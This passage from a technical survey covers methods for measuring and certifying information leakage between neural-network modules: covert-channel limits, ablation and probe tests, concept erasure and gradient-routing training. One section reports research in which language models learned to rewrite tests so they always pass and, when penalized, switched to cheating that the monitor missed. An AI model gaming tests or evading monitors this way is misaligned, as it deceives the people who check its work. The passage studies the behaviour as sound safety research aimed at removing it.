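Usable information can therefore increase as data passes through a network, while Shannon leakage cannot. If A is the observer, the class of observers should include everything that A's remaining layers could compute, and preferably everything they could compute after fine-tuning. A person who copies A's activations and studies them elsewhere is not limited to that class, so the certificate should use one of the stricter measures in that case. Usable information is also hard to bound from above in practice, because the best observer in a large class has to be found by training, which may fail.

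### The Orange Book's limits

Once a leak has been measured, someone has to decide how much leakage to allow. The best-known limits come from the US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating secure computers, first published in 1983 and nicknamed the Orange Book. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a channel of more than 100 bits per second "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, but says the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second. The guideline accepts some leakage because slowing a channel often slows the computer for everyone.

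*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains how to calculate a covert channel's bandwidth. If N(t) is the number of different messages a sender can transmit in time t, the capacity is the limit of log₂ N(t) / t as t grows. Suppose sending a 0 takes one millisecond and sending a 1 takes two. Then N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2), so the number of messages grows by a factor of about 1.618 per millisecond, and the capacity is 694 bits per second. The estimate should assume that no other program adds noise or delay. Gligor also recommends adding up the bandwidths of channels that work in parallel, although the Orange Book doesn't require it. For modules, this means adding up the bandwidths of every channel in Kemmerer's matrix.

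Gligor's examples are from Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, on a desktop computer of the time. A channel that used a full table of files carried 47.6 bits per second, while one that used directories carried only 0.5 because its operations were slower. A machine a thousand times faster could raise the directory channel to about 500 bits per second without any change in the design. *Covert Channels Analysis Recommendations* cites a 1996 warning, in a report for the US Naval Research Laboratory, that faster computers would make fast covert channels much more likely.

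Gligor says that the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second are "not justified based on any specific policy". Two examples show why one limit can't suit every secret. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could be acceptable for a set of 10,000 satellite images, each of about two million bits, because an hour of leaking would reveal less than 0.2% of the set. Even 0.1 bits per second would be too fast for a 64-bit encryption key used for eight hours, because the whole key would leak in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests 0.002 bits per second for the key, so that it expires before all of it leaks.

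### A limit for modules

Bits per second is a poor unit for modules because it depends on the speed of the hardware. At 50 tokens per second, the noisy channel with 1,000 coordinates carries about 360 bits per second, well above what the Orange Book calls high. A limit of 1 bit per second would allow 0.02 bits per token at that speed. But a server can process a prompt much faster than it generates an answer, and at 5,000 tokens per second the same 0.02 bits per token would be 100 bits per second.

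Bits per token is a better unit because the network's design and number formats determine the capacity per token, regardless of hardware. It is also better than bits per forward pass, since one pass may process a whole prompt or just one new token. The capacity is the logarithm of the number of values that A can receive at one position. A has no clock, so transmission times don't matter. Neither unit makes sense for the training claim. What A learns from B's data stays in A's parameters, so the limit has to apply to the whole training run.

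A small limit per token doesn't protect an unchanging secret for long. In a transformer, A can look back at earlier positions and combine what leaked there. In Smith's example, testing one password guess and asking whether the password comes before a given word alphabetically can each leak 1 bit. With 1,024 possible passwords, ten guesses leave the attacker with about a 1% chance of naming the right one, but ten well-chosen alphabetical questions identify it with certainty. A certifier who knows only the leakage per token should assume that the bits add up.

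The limit should depend on the secret and how long it needs protection. Suppose B has read a 64-bit key, and nobody should have a better than 1 in 2⁴⁸ chance of guessing it from A's activations. The whole conversation may then leak at most 16 bits. If conversations can last 2,000 tokens, that is 0.008 bits per token on average. A developer could meet this limit exactly by letting B reach A only through a core that sends one of four values every 250 tokens, which makes eight messages of 2 bits each. The messages must come at fixed positions, or their timing would carry information too.

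A researcher who wants to interpret A on its own needs a limit on how much B can change A's output. A limit in bits is less useful for this because one bit from B can reverse A's answer, for example from "approve" to "refuse", and an explanation of A that ignores B would then be wrong. B might also send A thousands of bits that hardly change what A does.

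## Testing for leaks with interventions, probes and search

Large language models fail the graph check and are too big for useful proofs from the weights, so evidence about their modules has to come from running them. One pair of runs can prove that B affects A, but a test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on which values the tester put into B, how they chose the inputs, and which parts of A they compared.

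### Comparing pairs of runs

The basic test follows the run-time formula a(x, b) = a(x, b′):

1. Run the model on an input x and record A's activations in every layer, along with A's outputs.
2. Run it on x again without changing anything. If A's activations differ, the software or hardware is adding differences of its own, and the tester has to remove them first.
3. Run it on x once more, but overwrite B's activations in one layer with other values from the permitted set V. Let everything after that layer recompute, including normalization.
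4. Compare A's activations with the first run, layer by layer, and then compare the outputs. The first layer that differs shows where the signal crosses.
5. Repeat with other inputs, layers and values.

Testing only a model's outputs can miss a lot of the information that remains inside it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports tests of seven methods for making an image classifier forget one class. Several reduced the classifier's accuracy on that class to zero, yet a linear classifier could still recognize the class from the network's internal features.

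Security researchers have measured how much the design of such tests matters. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) planted bugs in simple model processors that were supposed to satisfy noninterference, then used random testing to look for the leaks. Two random starting states almost never agree on their public parts, so the researchers generated one state and changed only its secret parts to make the other. With programs made of random instructions, they missed two of six bugs in five minutes, because the average program crashed or stopped after less than one step. With short sequences of instructions that made sense together, they found all six, in 18.6 seconds on average. Refinements such as skipping instructions that would crash the machine cut the average to 0.2 seconds.

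On a more complex processor, the fastest method was to start from arbitrary states, run a single step and compare the results. It found every bug in under 20 milliseconds. The equivalent for a network is to feed chosen activations into one layer and compare A's activations in the next, which can reveal a leak even if it doesn't reach the output. But a processor or network may never reach the chosen starting state in use, and then the reported leak can't happen.

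### What to put in place of B's activations

The replacement determines which question the test answers.

| Replacement for B's activations | Question about A |
|---|---|
| Zeros | Does A change if B is off? |
| B's average over many inputs | Does A depend on how B's activity varies between inputs? |
| B's activations on another input | Can A tell which input B is processing? |
| The constant that harms predictions least | How well can the model do without information from B? |
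| Values chosen to change A as much as possible | How strongly can B affect A? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between the first two by splitting a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Replacing the output with zeros removes both, while replacing it with the average removes only the variation. If B always adds 5 to A, only the zeros will reveal it. But zero isn't necessarily a neutral value, because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that it is arbitrary for the model.

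Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing a component's activations can harm predictions by deleting information the model needs or by "spoofing" later layers, which means giving them misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activations with a constant trained to harm predictions as little as possible. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out who received something. For the median component, the constant did 11.1% as much harm as zeros, 17.7% as much as activations from another input, and 33% as much as the average activation. Most of the harm in the usual tests therefore came from spoofing.

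Spoofing distorts measurements of a component's importance, but it is valid evidence in a leak test, because if false values in B can mislead A, then B can affect A. A certifier who used Li and Janson's constant would choose the replacement least likely to expose a leak.

The choice of replacement matters most when the tester keeps one part and replaces all the others, as Golechha and colleagues did with zeros in their ON interventions. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) identified the components that carried each prediction in a small language model. Replacing those components changed the prediction in 74% to 81% of cases, whichever replacement he used. When he kept them and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with activations from another input. His explanation is that most of the activity in the rest of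 the model counteracts the predicted word, and zeros remove that effect.

The choice of the other input can also change the conclusion. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) originally took its replacement activations from the next prompt in the list. In one set of prompts, that next prompt had the same sentences and pattern of answers with different invented labels, so its activations could only help the model. With better matched replacements, one model's score on that set fell from +0.49 to −0.28, and another of the paper's results reversed. In a leak test, replacements too similar to the original would make A look isolated because B had hardly changed.

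### How ablation differs from the purge

Ablation resembles the purge in Goguen and Meseguer's definition, since both compare a run that includes the source's activity with one that doesn't. But the purge deletes commands before the machine runs and leaves a sequence that users could have issued themselves, so the machine stays in states it can reach in normal use. Ablation keeps the input and deletes only B's response to it, which may create a combination of activations that no input produces.

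Suppose the input x is 0 or 1, module A computes a = x, and module B computes b = 1 − x. A's next layer contains the unit ReLU(a + b − 1). In normal use a + b is always 1, so the unit always outputs 0.

| B's activation | Unit's output for x = 0 | Unit's output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average (0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| From the other input | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation doesn't turn the unit on, but the other two replacements do. This is a leak under the toy policy, which lets B's activations take any finite value, but not under a claim that covers only combinations that real inputs produce.

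Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such a unit a hidden pathway in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They proved that exchanging single coordinates between natural activation vectors eventually produces an unnatural one, unless the natural vectors fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. For example, if the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They also found that three common types of intervention shift activations away from their natural distribution in practice. Two modules that read the same text will usually have correlated activations, so a tester should expect unnatural combinations.

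Grant and colleagues also use a small constructed network to show that an intervention can look harmless in one context and change the network's answer in another. They recommend reporting how far the altered activations are from natural ones, repeating the test in different contexts, and checking which units turn on. A certifier could then report leaks separately if they depend on units that never turn on in normal use. For the output claim, the tester can avoid the problem by changing the part of the input that B handles instead of the activations, because the network then produces every resulting state itself.

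### Searching for inputs that leak

Random replacements rarely find the worst case, but fairness researchers have developed better searches for a very similar problem. In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, but get different answers from a classifier. If no such pair exists, the classifier satisfies noninterference from the attribute to the answer.

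The search starts from real records and follows the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input affect the output. It changes the unprotected attributes to push the predictions for the two versions of a record apart. When it finds a pair with different predictions, it looks for more nearby. On tables of personal data, it found about 25 times as many violations as an earlier method in the same time. On text, where the search has to replace whole words, it found only 2.7 times as many as random changes did.

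*MAFT* (2024) describes a search that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, so a tester doesn't need direct access to it. The search found 5.6% more violations than a leading method that uses the gradient directly, but it was 16% slower.

*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a search that is better suited to bounding leakage. The goal is to find the record whose protected attributes can produce the largest number of distinguishable outputs. If a similar search found a fixed input x for which B can pass n different sets of activations to A, the channel's capacity would be at least log₂ n bits. This lower bound complements the upper bounds from counting every possible value.

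The tester applies gradient search to modules by maximizing the distance between a(x, b) and a(x, b′) over x, b and b′, keeping b and b′ inside V. The search can get stuck where the gradient is zero. In the earlier example g′(a, b) = a + ReLU(b) − 0.99·ReLU(b), a search that starts with two negative values of b has zero gradient and stays there, although b = 3 would expose the leak. It's therefore important to start from many points, including extreme ones. Even then, the largest effect found is only a lower bound on B's largest possible effect.

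### What 3,000 clean pairs prove

If a fraction p of pairs leak, the chance that n independent random pairs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a tester finds no leaks in 3,000 test pairs, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 pairs from the same distribution leak.

The pairs also have to be independent. 3,000 tokens from ten documents may provide little more evidence than ten independent pairs. The bound doesn't cover inputs that someone chooses on purpose. Suppose one prompt in a million opens a channel from B to A. A test with 3,000 random prompts has a 99.7% chance of missing the channel, but an attacker who knows such a prompt can use it every time.

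Leaks this rare can matter even without an attacker. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million may occur thousands of times a day in widely used models. Showing with 95% confidence that a leak is rarer than one in a million takes about three million clean pairs.

Other methods can estimate small probabilities with fewer runs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects the estimate for the change. If leaking inputs are 1,000 times as common in the new distribution, each one counts as a thousandth of a leak. The method works only if the search for such a distribution finds some leaking inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events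 in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and found that the search often fails for the rarest, giving an estimate of exactly zero.

Parulekar and Liu's own method searches through activations and divides the rare event into stages. If a tenth of the samples pass at each of six stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁶, though passing any single stage isn't rare. A tester could use the same idea for modules by setting a higher threshold for A's change at each stage. But the method samples from an approximation to the real distribution of activations, so its estimates can be too high or too low. They tested it only on transformers with up to four layers. A low estimate doesn't have the known confidence level of a bound from clean random pairs.

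### Testing a model from outside

All these tests except the estimated-gradient search require reading or changing the model's activations, which a customer who sends requests to a hosted model can't do. Tschantz and colleagues distinguish several kinds of analyst who see only a system's inputs and outputs, including testers, who can reset the system and run it again, and experimenters, who can choose some of the inputs but can't reset the system. Customers are usually experimenters, because the service may retain earlier requests or switch to a new version of the model.

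Tschantz and colleagues proved that an experimenter who can't reset a system can never be certain that it has interference or that it has noninterference. If the output changes after the experimenter changes the secret input, a system with noninterference might have produced the same series of outputs whatever the inputs were. If the output stays the same, a system with interference might have behaved identically so far but would respond to a secret input that the experimenter didn't try. Resetting the system solves the first problem, because two runs from the same state with different outputs prove interference. The second problem remains until the experimenter has tried every relevant pair of inputs.

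Experimenters can still get statistical evidence of interference using the methods of drug trials, because interference is equivalent to a causal effect with the other inputs fixed. They randomly assign separate sessions to two groups that differ only in the secret input, then compare the outputs. To judge whether a difference is due to chance, they shuffle the group labels many times. If only 1% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Tschantz and colleagues developed this approach for detecting interference and left the detection of noninterference to future work.

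The result applies to the whole system the experimenter interacts with. In the online advertising study, Google might pass information about a visitor to an advertiser, whose response then changes the adverts. With a hosted model, a content filter or search tool could cause a difference in the output, so the experiment can't show that the difference came from module B.

### Whose information is it?

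A probe is a classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. To find out whether A contains information about a feature s that B handles, the tester records A's activations on many inputs, trains a probe to predict s from them, and measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs. If the probe clearly does better than always guessing the most common value of s, A contains information about s.

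A probe's failure shows only that this type of probe, trained this way, couldn't find the information. A more powerful probe can miss information that a simpler one finds. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) reports attempts to recover information that image models were supposed to have forgotten. After one forgetting method, a linear probe scored 88.1% and a small neural network scored 87.1%, although the neural network could in principle compute everything the linear probe does.

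A probe's success doesn't show where the information came from. Modules often read the same input, so A may have computed s without B. Suppose the input is a number x, A stores x and B stores its sign. A probe can read the sign from A perfectly, even if the modules aren't connected. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* provides a realistic example. Its comparison was a retrained model, which researchers in this field usually treat as the ideal result of forgetting. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe still scored 83.3% on that model and a neural network probe scored 86.7%, probably because the probes could use features the model had learned for other purposes.

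To find out whether s came from B, the tester can combine a probe with an intervention. The tester trains the probe on normal runs, then keeps x fixed and replaces B's activations with those from an input with a different value of s. The replacement has to cover every layer up to the one the probe reads, because otherwise A could still receive s from an earlier layer of B.

| After the replacement | Likely explanation |
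|---|---|
| The probe's answer changes to B's new value of s | A got at least some of its information about s from B |
| A changes, but the probe's answer doesn't | B affects A, but A may have computed s itself |
| A stays exactly the same | On this input and replacement, A's information about s didn't come from B |

The origin matters only for the run-time claim, since the output claim forbids s from affecting A's outputs by any route. But a probe alone can't show that the output claim is violated, because A may contain s without using it.

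### The limits of erasure

A developer who finds s in A might try to remove it from the signals that B sends. Concept erasure methods transform activation vectors so that probes can no longer read a chosen concept, while keeping as much other information as possible. One well-known method, LEACE, mathematically guarantees that no linear predictor of the concept can do better than the best constant guess after the erasure, according to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026).

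This guarantee isn't enough for a module that contains ReLUs. As in the earlier example with two random bits, two units in A can recover a secret exactly even when no linear predictor can detect it.

*Operational Abstractions* also warns that a later part of the model may infer the concept from other information. In a collection of biographies where most nurses are women, for example, keeping the profession also keeps some information about gender. To check for this, its experiments include separate probes for each task category and a nonlinear probe. The paper doesn't claim that its results guarantee complete removal.

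In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) come closer to a general guarantee. They train one network to turn each activation vector into a new vector z that should be statistically independent of the concept, and a second network to reconstruct the original vector from z and the concept's value. They prove that if the independence and reconstruction are both perfect, z keeps all the information in the original vector except what it reveals about the concept. The proof assumes that this other information is independent of the concept, which isn't true of gender and profession in real biographies. Training on a limited sample also isn't guaranteed to achieve either independence or perfect reconstruction.

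They tested the method on vectors that four language models produced from short biographies, and used trained classifiers to recover gender and profession from those vectors. The earlier method in the table is Obliviator, the strongest before theirs.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
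| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Simai and colleagues describe 56% as approximately chance. If so, the LLaMA vectors in this comparison still leak at least log₂(0.63/0.56) ≈ 0.17 bits of min-entropy about each person's gender. The BERT result is better, but it shows only that their classifiers couldn't recover more.

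Developers can also reduce the number of dimensions in the erased vectors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as its method keeps fewer dimensions. Limiting the number of distinct values that B can send would be even better for a certificate, because that limits the leak however good the probe is.

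## Auditing which training data reached which module

The training claim is that A would have the same parameters if B's training data were different. This is a comparison between two training runs, but an auditor usually sees the result of only one, and the weights don't record which documents changed them. The auditor therefore has to examine how the developer arranged the training, or test what information A seems to contain and try to infer where it came from.

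### One expert per security domain

Tiwari and colleagues take the first approach. In one of their examples, a company trains a coding assistant on its private repositories, although each engineer may read only some of them. The company divides the training data into security domains, such as one per repository, and gives each user a policy that lists the permitted domains. Let T and T′ be two versions of the whole training set that agree on every permitted domain. The model satisfies noninterference for that policy if, for every request,

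output(T, policy, request) = output(T′, policy, request)

The output here is the full probability distribution over possible answers, including where the answer ends. The forbidden domains may differ between T and T′ in any way.

One approach freezes a model trained on public text and trains a separate expert for each domain. The experts are adapters, small blocks of extra weights inserted into every layer. Each expert learns only from its own domain, so no other domain can affect its weights. Fine-tuning all the weights for each domain improved predictions by at most 0.1% over adapters and required much more storage.

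Choosing between the experts is harder, because an ordinary router learns from all the data, so its choices could reveal something about forbidden domains. Tiwari and colleagues propose three rules that avoid a learned router. The first rule applies when the user says which domain the request belongs to. It looks up how well each expert predicts text from that domain and picks the best ones the user may access (three by default). It returns an error if the user names a forbidden domain. The second rule doesn't need the user to name a domain. It turns part of the request into a vector and picks the permitted domains with the most similar vectors, with a bonus for those that have more training data.

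The third rule is faster because it groups similar domains in advance and searches only the group nearest to the request. It recalculates each group's centre from the permitted domains, but it uses every domain to form the groups, which seems to violate the definition. Suppose three domains have vectors pointing at 0°, 40° and 100°, the user may access the first two, and the developer wants two groups. The natural groups are {0°, 40°} and {100°}, so a request near 40° uses both permitted experts. If different data moved the forbidden domain's vector to 50°, the groups would be {0°} and {40°, 50°}, and the same request would use only one permitted expert. A certifier should accept this rule only if the groups come from public data or from the permitted domains alone. Settings such as the number of experts need the same care, because tuning them on every domain's text lets that text affect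 every user.

The model then runs the chosen experts in parallel and averages their predictions, giving more weight to experts that better predicted the text so far. If one of two experts gave that text three times the probability the other did, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The averaging uses only permitted experts, so it adds no leak.

### Accuracy, cost and a looser definition

Tiwari and colleagues tested GPT-2 on posts from 50 Reddit forums, treating each forum as a domain. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, where lower is better. Compared with the public model, the experts lowered perplexity by 11.5% on average for users with access to one forum, and by about 38% for users with access to all of them. Fine-tuning one model on all 50 forums, which provides no protection, lowered it by about 48%. On 79 code repositories, the experts lowered perplexity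 by 44–62% and the unprotected model lowered it by about 75%.

Answers took at most 1.9% longer, even with 10,000 domains, and each graphics processor needed up to 13% more memory. But these figures assume three processors run the three experts at the same time, so the system needs about three times the hardware. Merging the experts' weights into one adapter avoids the extra hardware, though perplexity then fell by at most 29%.

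They also define a looser property, ε-noninterference. For every set O of possible outputs, it requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P(output in O, trained on T) / P(output in O, trained on T′) ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0.1, replacing all the forbidden data can raise the probability of any answer by at most 10.5%. The formula resembles differential privacy but limits the influence of whole domains, where differential privacy usually limits that of a single training example. One answer can multiply an observer's chance of guessing the forbidden data by at most e^ε, so the min-entropy leakage is at most 1.44ε bits, or 0.14 bits when ε = 0.1. Leakage can add up over repeated requests. Tiwari and colleagues leave building a model that uses this extra freedom to future work.

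### How GRAM divides the updates

Adapters add knowledge to a finished model. GRAM, the method of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, separates subjects while the model first learns language. With a core E₁ and modules E₂ to E_N, each feed-forward block computes

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core also includes everything else in the transformer, such as attention and normalization.

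In GRAM's version of gradient routing, two probabilities control how much the parts share:

| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject | Core and that subject's module | The module always, the core with probability p_as |
| Ordinary text | Core, plus a random module with probability p_cr | Every part that runs |

The first probability, p_as, lets the core benefit from restricted text. The second, p_cr, trains the core to work both with and without the modules. The main experiment set p_as to 0.5 and p_cr to 0.2, so about half the virology batches also trained the core that every user receives. The training claim therefore fails for the core by design, since different virology data would have produced different core weights.

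A narrower guarantee holds exactly. When a module's m is 0, its weights cannot affect the output, and the operator can delete them. A graph check could confirm this. But the guarantee does not cover what the core learned from the same data, which the developers could only measure.

### What the scores measure

The compute ratio measures how well a model has learned a subject by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which the ordinary model predicted text on that subject equally well. A ratio of 0.6 for virology means that the model is as good at virology as the ordinary model was 60% of the way through its training. The ratio for a withheld subject should be low, but it won't be zero, because general language skills help with any text.

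The main test used an 800-million-parameter model, 16 billion tokens of general text, and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM scored close to five separate models trained on filtered data, with about a fifth of the training compute. Removing a module worsened its predictions mainly on specialized words, such as "fission" and "scission" in a sentence about nuclear physics.

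As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio for withheld subjects fell while general performance stayed roughly level. Filtered models showed the same trend. The comparison covers only the configuration with the virology module on, and the two largest sizes had one training run each.

In smaller tests on children's stories, the ratio for withheld topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89 as p_as rose from 0 to 1. The ratio for ordinary stories also rose, from 0.90 to 0.97, so more separation made the shared model somewhat worse.

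### Influence without a direct update

Setting p_as to 0 would stop restricted examples from updating the core directly, but they could still affect it through the modules. Suppose the model computes c·x + m·x, where c belongs to the core and m to a module. Restricted data train only m. Ordinary data, for which the right answer is x, then train only c while the module is running. c settles at 1 − m, so if the restricted data left m at 0.4, c settles at 0.6. Someone who reads c after the module is removed can then work out m, even though no restricted example updated c.

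Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) call this co-adaptation in *Memorization Sinks*. For a simple linear network with one part reserved for a particular example, they proved that deleting that part does not give the network that training without the example would have produced. Their analysis predicts that the difference grows with more training. They also saw the effect in a small transformer, where removing the reserved neurons harmed predictions on new text more as training went on.

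In GRAM, this path opens whenever a module runs on ordinary text. Closing it would require setting both probabilities to 0, which the published tests never did. With p_cr at 0 and p_as at 0.3, the core by itself scored 0.98 on ordinary stories but only 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never been trained on such stories.

The training program can also let data reach the wrong module. To save memory, programs often add up the gradients (the proposed weight changes) from several small batches before applying them. If those batches have different labels, a gradient meant for one module can end up in another's total. The GRAM paper describes this problem and a fix, in which any part that shouldn't learn from a batch runs on a copy of its weights that passes no gradient back. The paper considers leaks into the core largely harmless because the core already trains on restricted data,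 but a strict claim about which data trained each module would not allow them.

Training programs also usually limit the total size of an update. If all the modules share one limit, a large gradient in B shrinks A's update, much as a shared normalization step lets B affect A when the model runs. GRAM's training limits update size, so an auditor should check whether each module has its own limit.

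The same paper tests an alternative without these paths between subjects and the core. The developer trains the core on ordinary text only, freezes it, and then trains one adapter for each restricted subject. Changing the virology data would then change only the virology adapter, provided the other settings stay fixed. This method did about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter test, so it is the better choice for a certificate when the labels are reliable. GRAM did better when several modules were on at once and when many labels were missing.

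### When labels are missing

Missing labels are likely in practice. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that can find 98% of documents on hazardous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flags at that setting are relevant. A developer who sets it to flag fewer documents will miss more of the dangerous ones.

The GRAM paper tested this by training 400-million-parameter models with half the labels hidden. The filtered model treated unlabelled text as ordinary text, while GRAM ran and updated every part of the model on it. On the restricted subjects, the compute ratio was 0.85 for the filtered model and 0.60 for GRAM with its modules off. GRAM was slightly worse on ordinary text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

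Filtering still satisfies the training claim here, because the filtered model is never trained on the labelled virology documents and so they have no effect on it. Yet the filtered model knows more virology than GRAM's core, which fails the claim. The claim covers only labelled data, but an operator usually wants to withhold the whole subject. A certificate of the training claim should therefore also include an estimate of how many relevant documents the labels missed.

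GRAM's advantage may come from absorption. Once labelled examples have made a module good at virology, unlabelled virology examples may mostly strengthen that module rather than the core. Shilov and colleagues studied this with a related method, selective gradient masking. They reserve one of the 32 attention heads and a few feed-forward units in each layer for the subject they want to remove. Labelled examples of that subject update only the reserved weights. Examples known to be ordinary run with the reserved weights off, and uncertain examples update all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

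They tested it on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and measured leakage in equivalent training text. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was

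965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

The leakage of a filtered model is 1 by definition, because it learns from every Spanish story the filter misses. For a model with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed below 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

This is good evidence that absorption happens, but it isn't a bound in bits. 965,000 tokens is several novels' worth of text. The measure may also be too low, because removing weights can make a model assign far too low probabilities to Spanish words even though it still contains information about them. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results but not in the leakage figures.

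Strict masking also makes the model worse at the restricted subject for users who are allowed to access it. On Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject, the complete model before removal was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power. A looser version of masking raised this to 70% but left more biology knowledge in the model after the removal.

### Isolating single documents

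Ghosal and colleagues want to remove memorized documents while keeping the general skills the model learned from them. They therefore let every document update the shared neurons, and their method doesn't mask gradients. In their small-scale tests, they set aside 30% of the feed-forward neurons as "sinks". Each document's identifier selects 30% of the sinks, and only those sinks run when the model trains on that document.

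The idea is that shared neurons partly forget a document while they learn from others. The document's sink neurons are off for most other documents, so they keep what they learned from it, which leaves less for the shared neurons to memorize. After training, the developer deletes all the sink neurons.

To test this, Ghosal and colleagues repeated 100 stories 128 times each among 20,000 others. An ordinary model memorized the repeated stories almost perfectly, with a loss near zero. After the sinks were deleted, the new model's loss on these stories was about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them. In language models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. Some memorization therefore remained in the shared neurons, since the method does not prevent it there. The method still worked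 when up to 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%. They did not test whether an attacker could extract the documents.

### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and a program rewards the ones that seem successful. Models can learn to earn the reward by cheating, for example by replacing a test with one that always passes. Ward, Hu and colleagues tried to confine such cheating to an adapter they could delete (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026).

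The GRAFT method adds two adapters to a frozen model. If a monitor detects cheating in an attempt, only the "forget" adapter learns from it. Otherwise both adapters learn. Some training also runs with only the "retain" adapter on, usually on tasks where cheating is impossible. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on arithmetic puzzles with a monitor that could detect only one of three ways to cheat. Penalizing detected cheating led the model to switch to an undetected method, which it used in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the complete model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. After the forget adapter was deleted, the model almost never cheated, and the share of puzzles it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

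The training claim is harder to apply here because the attempts are not a fixed set of data. The model makes them while both adapters are running, so what the forget adapter has learned affects which attempts the retain adapter receives next. In the formula θ(E, D, z), changing D therefore also changes E. A strict certificate would have to count this influence as interference, even though Ward and colleagues think it can help, since a model that already earns its reward through detected cheating has less reason to discover other ways.

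The same problem doesn't arise in their largest experiment, in which a 32-billion-parameter model learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half the attempts involved cheating, and the labels identified only a fifth of those. When asked to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data and the original model before this training each cheated about 30% of the time.

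This is a good safety result, though from a single training run, but it is also a sign of interference. If the cheating examples had not affected the retain adapter, the GRAFT model should respond roughly like the filtered one. Training with those examples probably made the deployed model less willing to cheat. Noninterference requires the deployed model to match one that never saw the data, so cheating less than that model doesn't count as stronger separation.

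Their evidence on absorption is also weaker than that of Shilov and colleagues. In exploratory tests, gradient sizes did not strongly separate the two adapters.

### Testing audits with planted knowledge

Auditors can't easily tell whether their methods work, because in most models nobody knows which weights store a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters in which those weights are known. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups. Each group's data, such as phone numbers and birth cities, could update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text updated all the weights, and the models' general abilities stayed about the same.

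They then used existing unlearning methods to try to remove three of the groups and keep the others. The methods seemed to work, judging by the outputs, but they had mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the facts. When the researchers gave a simple method the correct locations, it removed the facts well and resisted those attacks.

An auditor of modules could use the same approach as a positive control. The developer would train a second copy of the model, deliberately letting some of B's invented records update A, and the auditor would try to find them. If the audit misses a planted leak, finding no leaks in the real model is not evidence that it has none. The planted locations are an imperfect reference because ordinary text trained all the weights while the planted facts were present, so other weights may have adapted to those facts.

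### Can elicitation replace a leakage bound?

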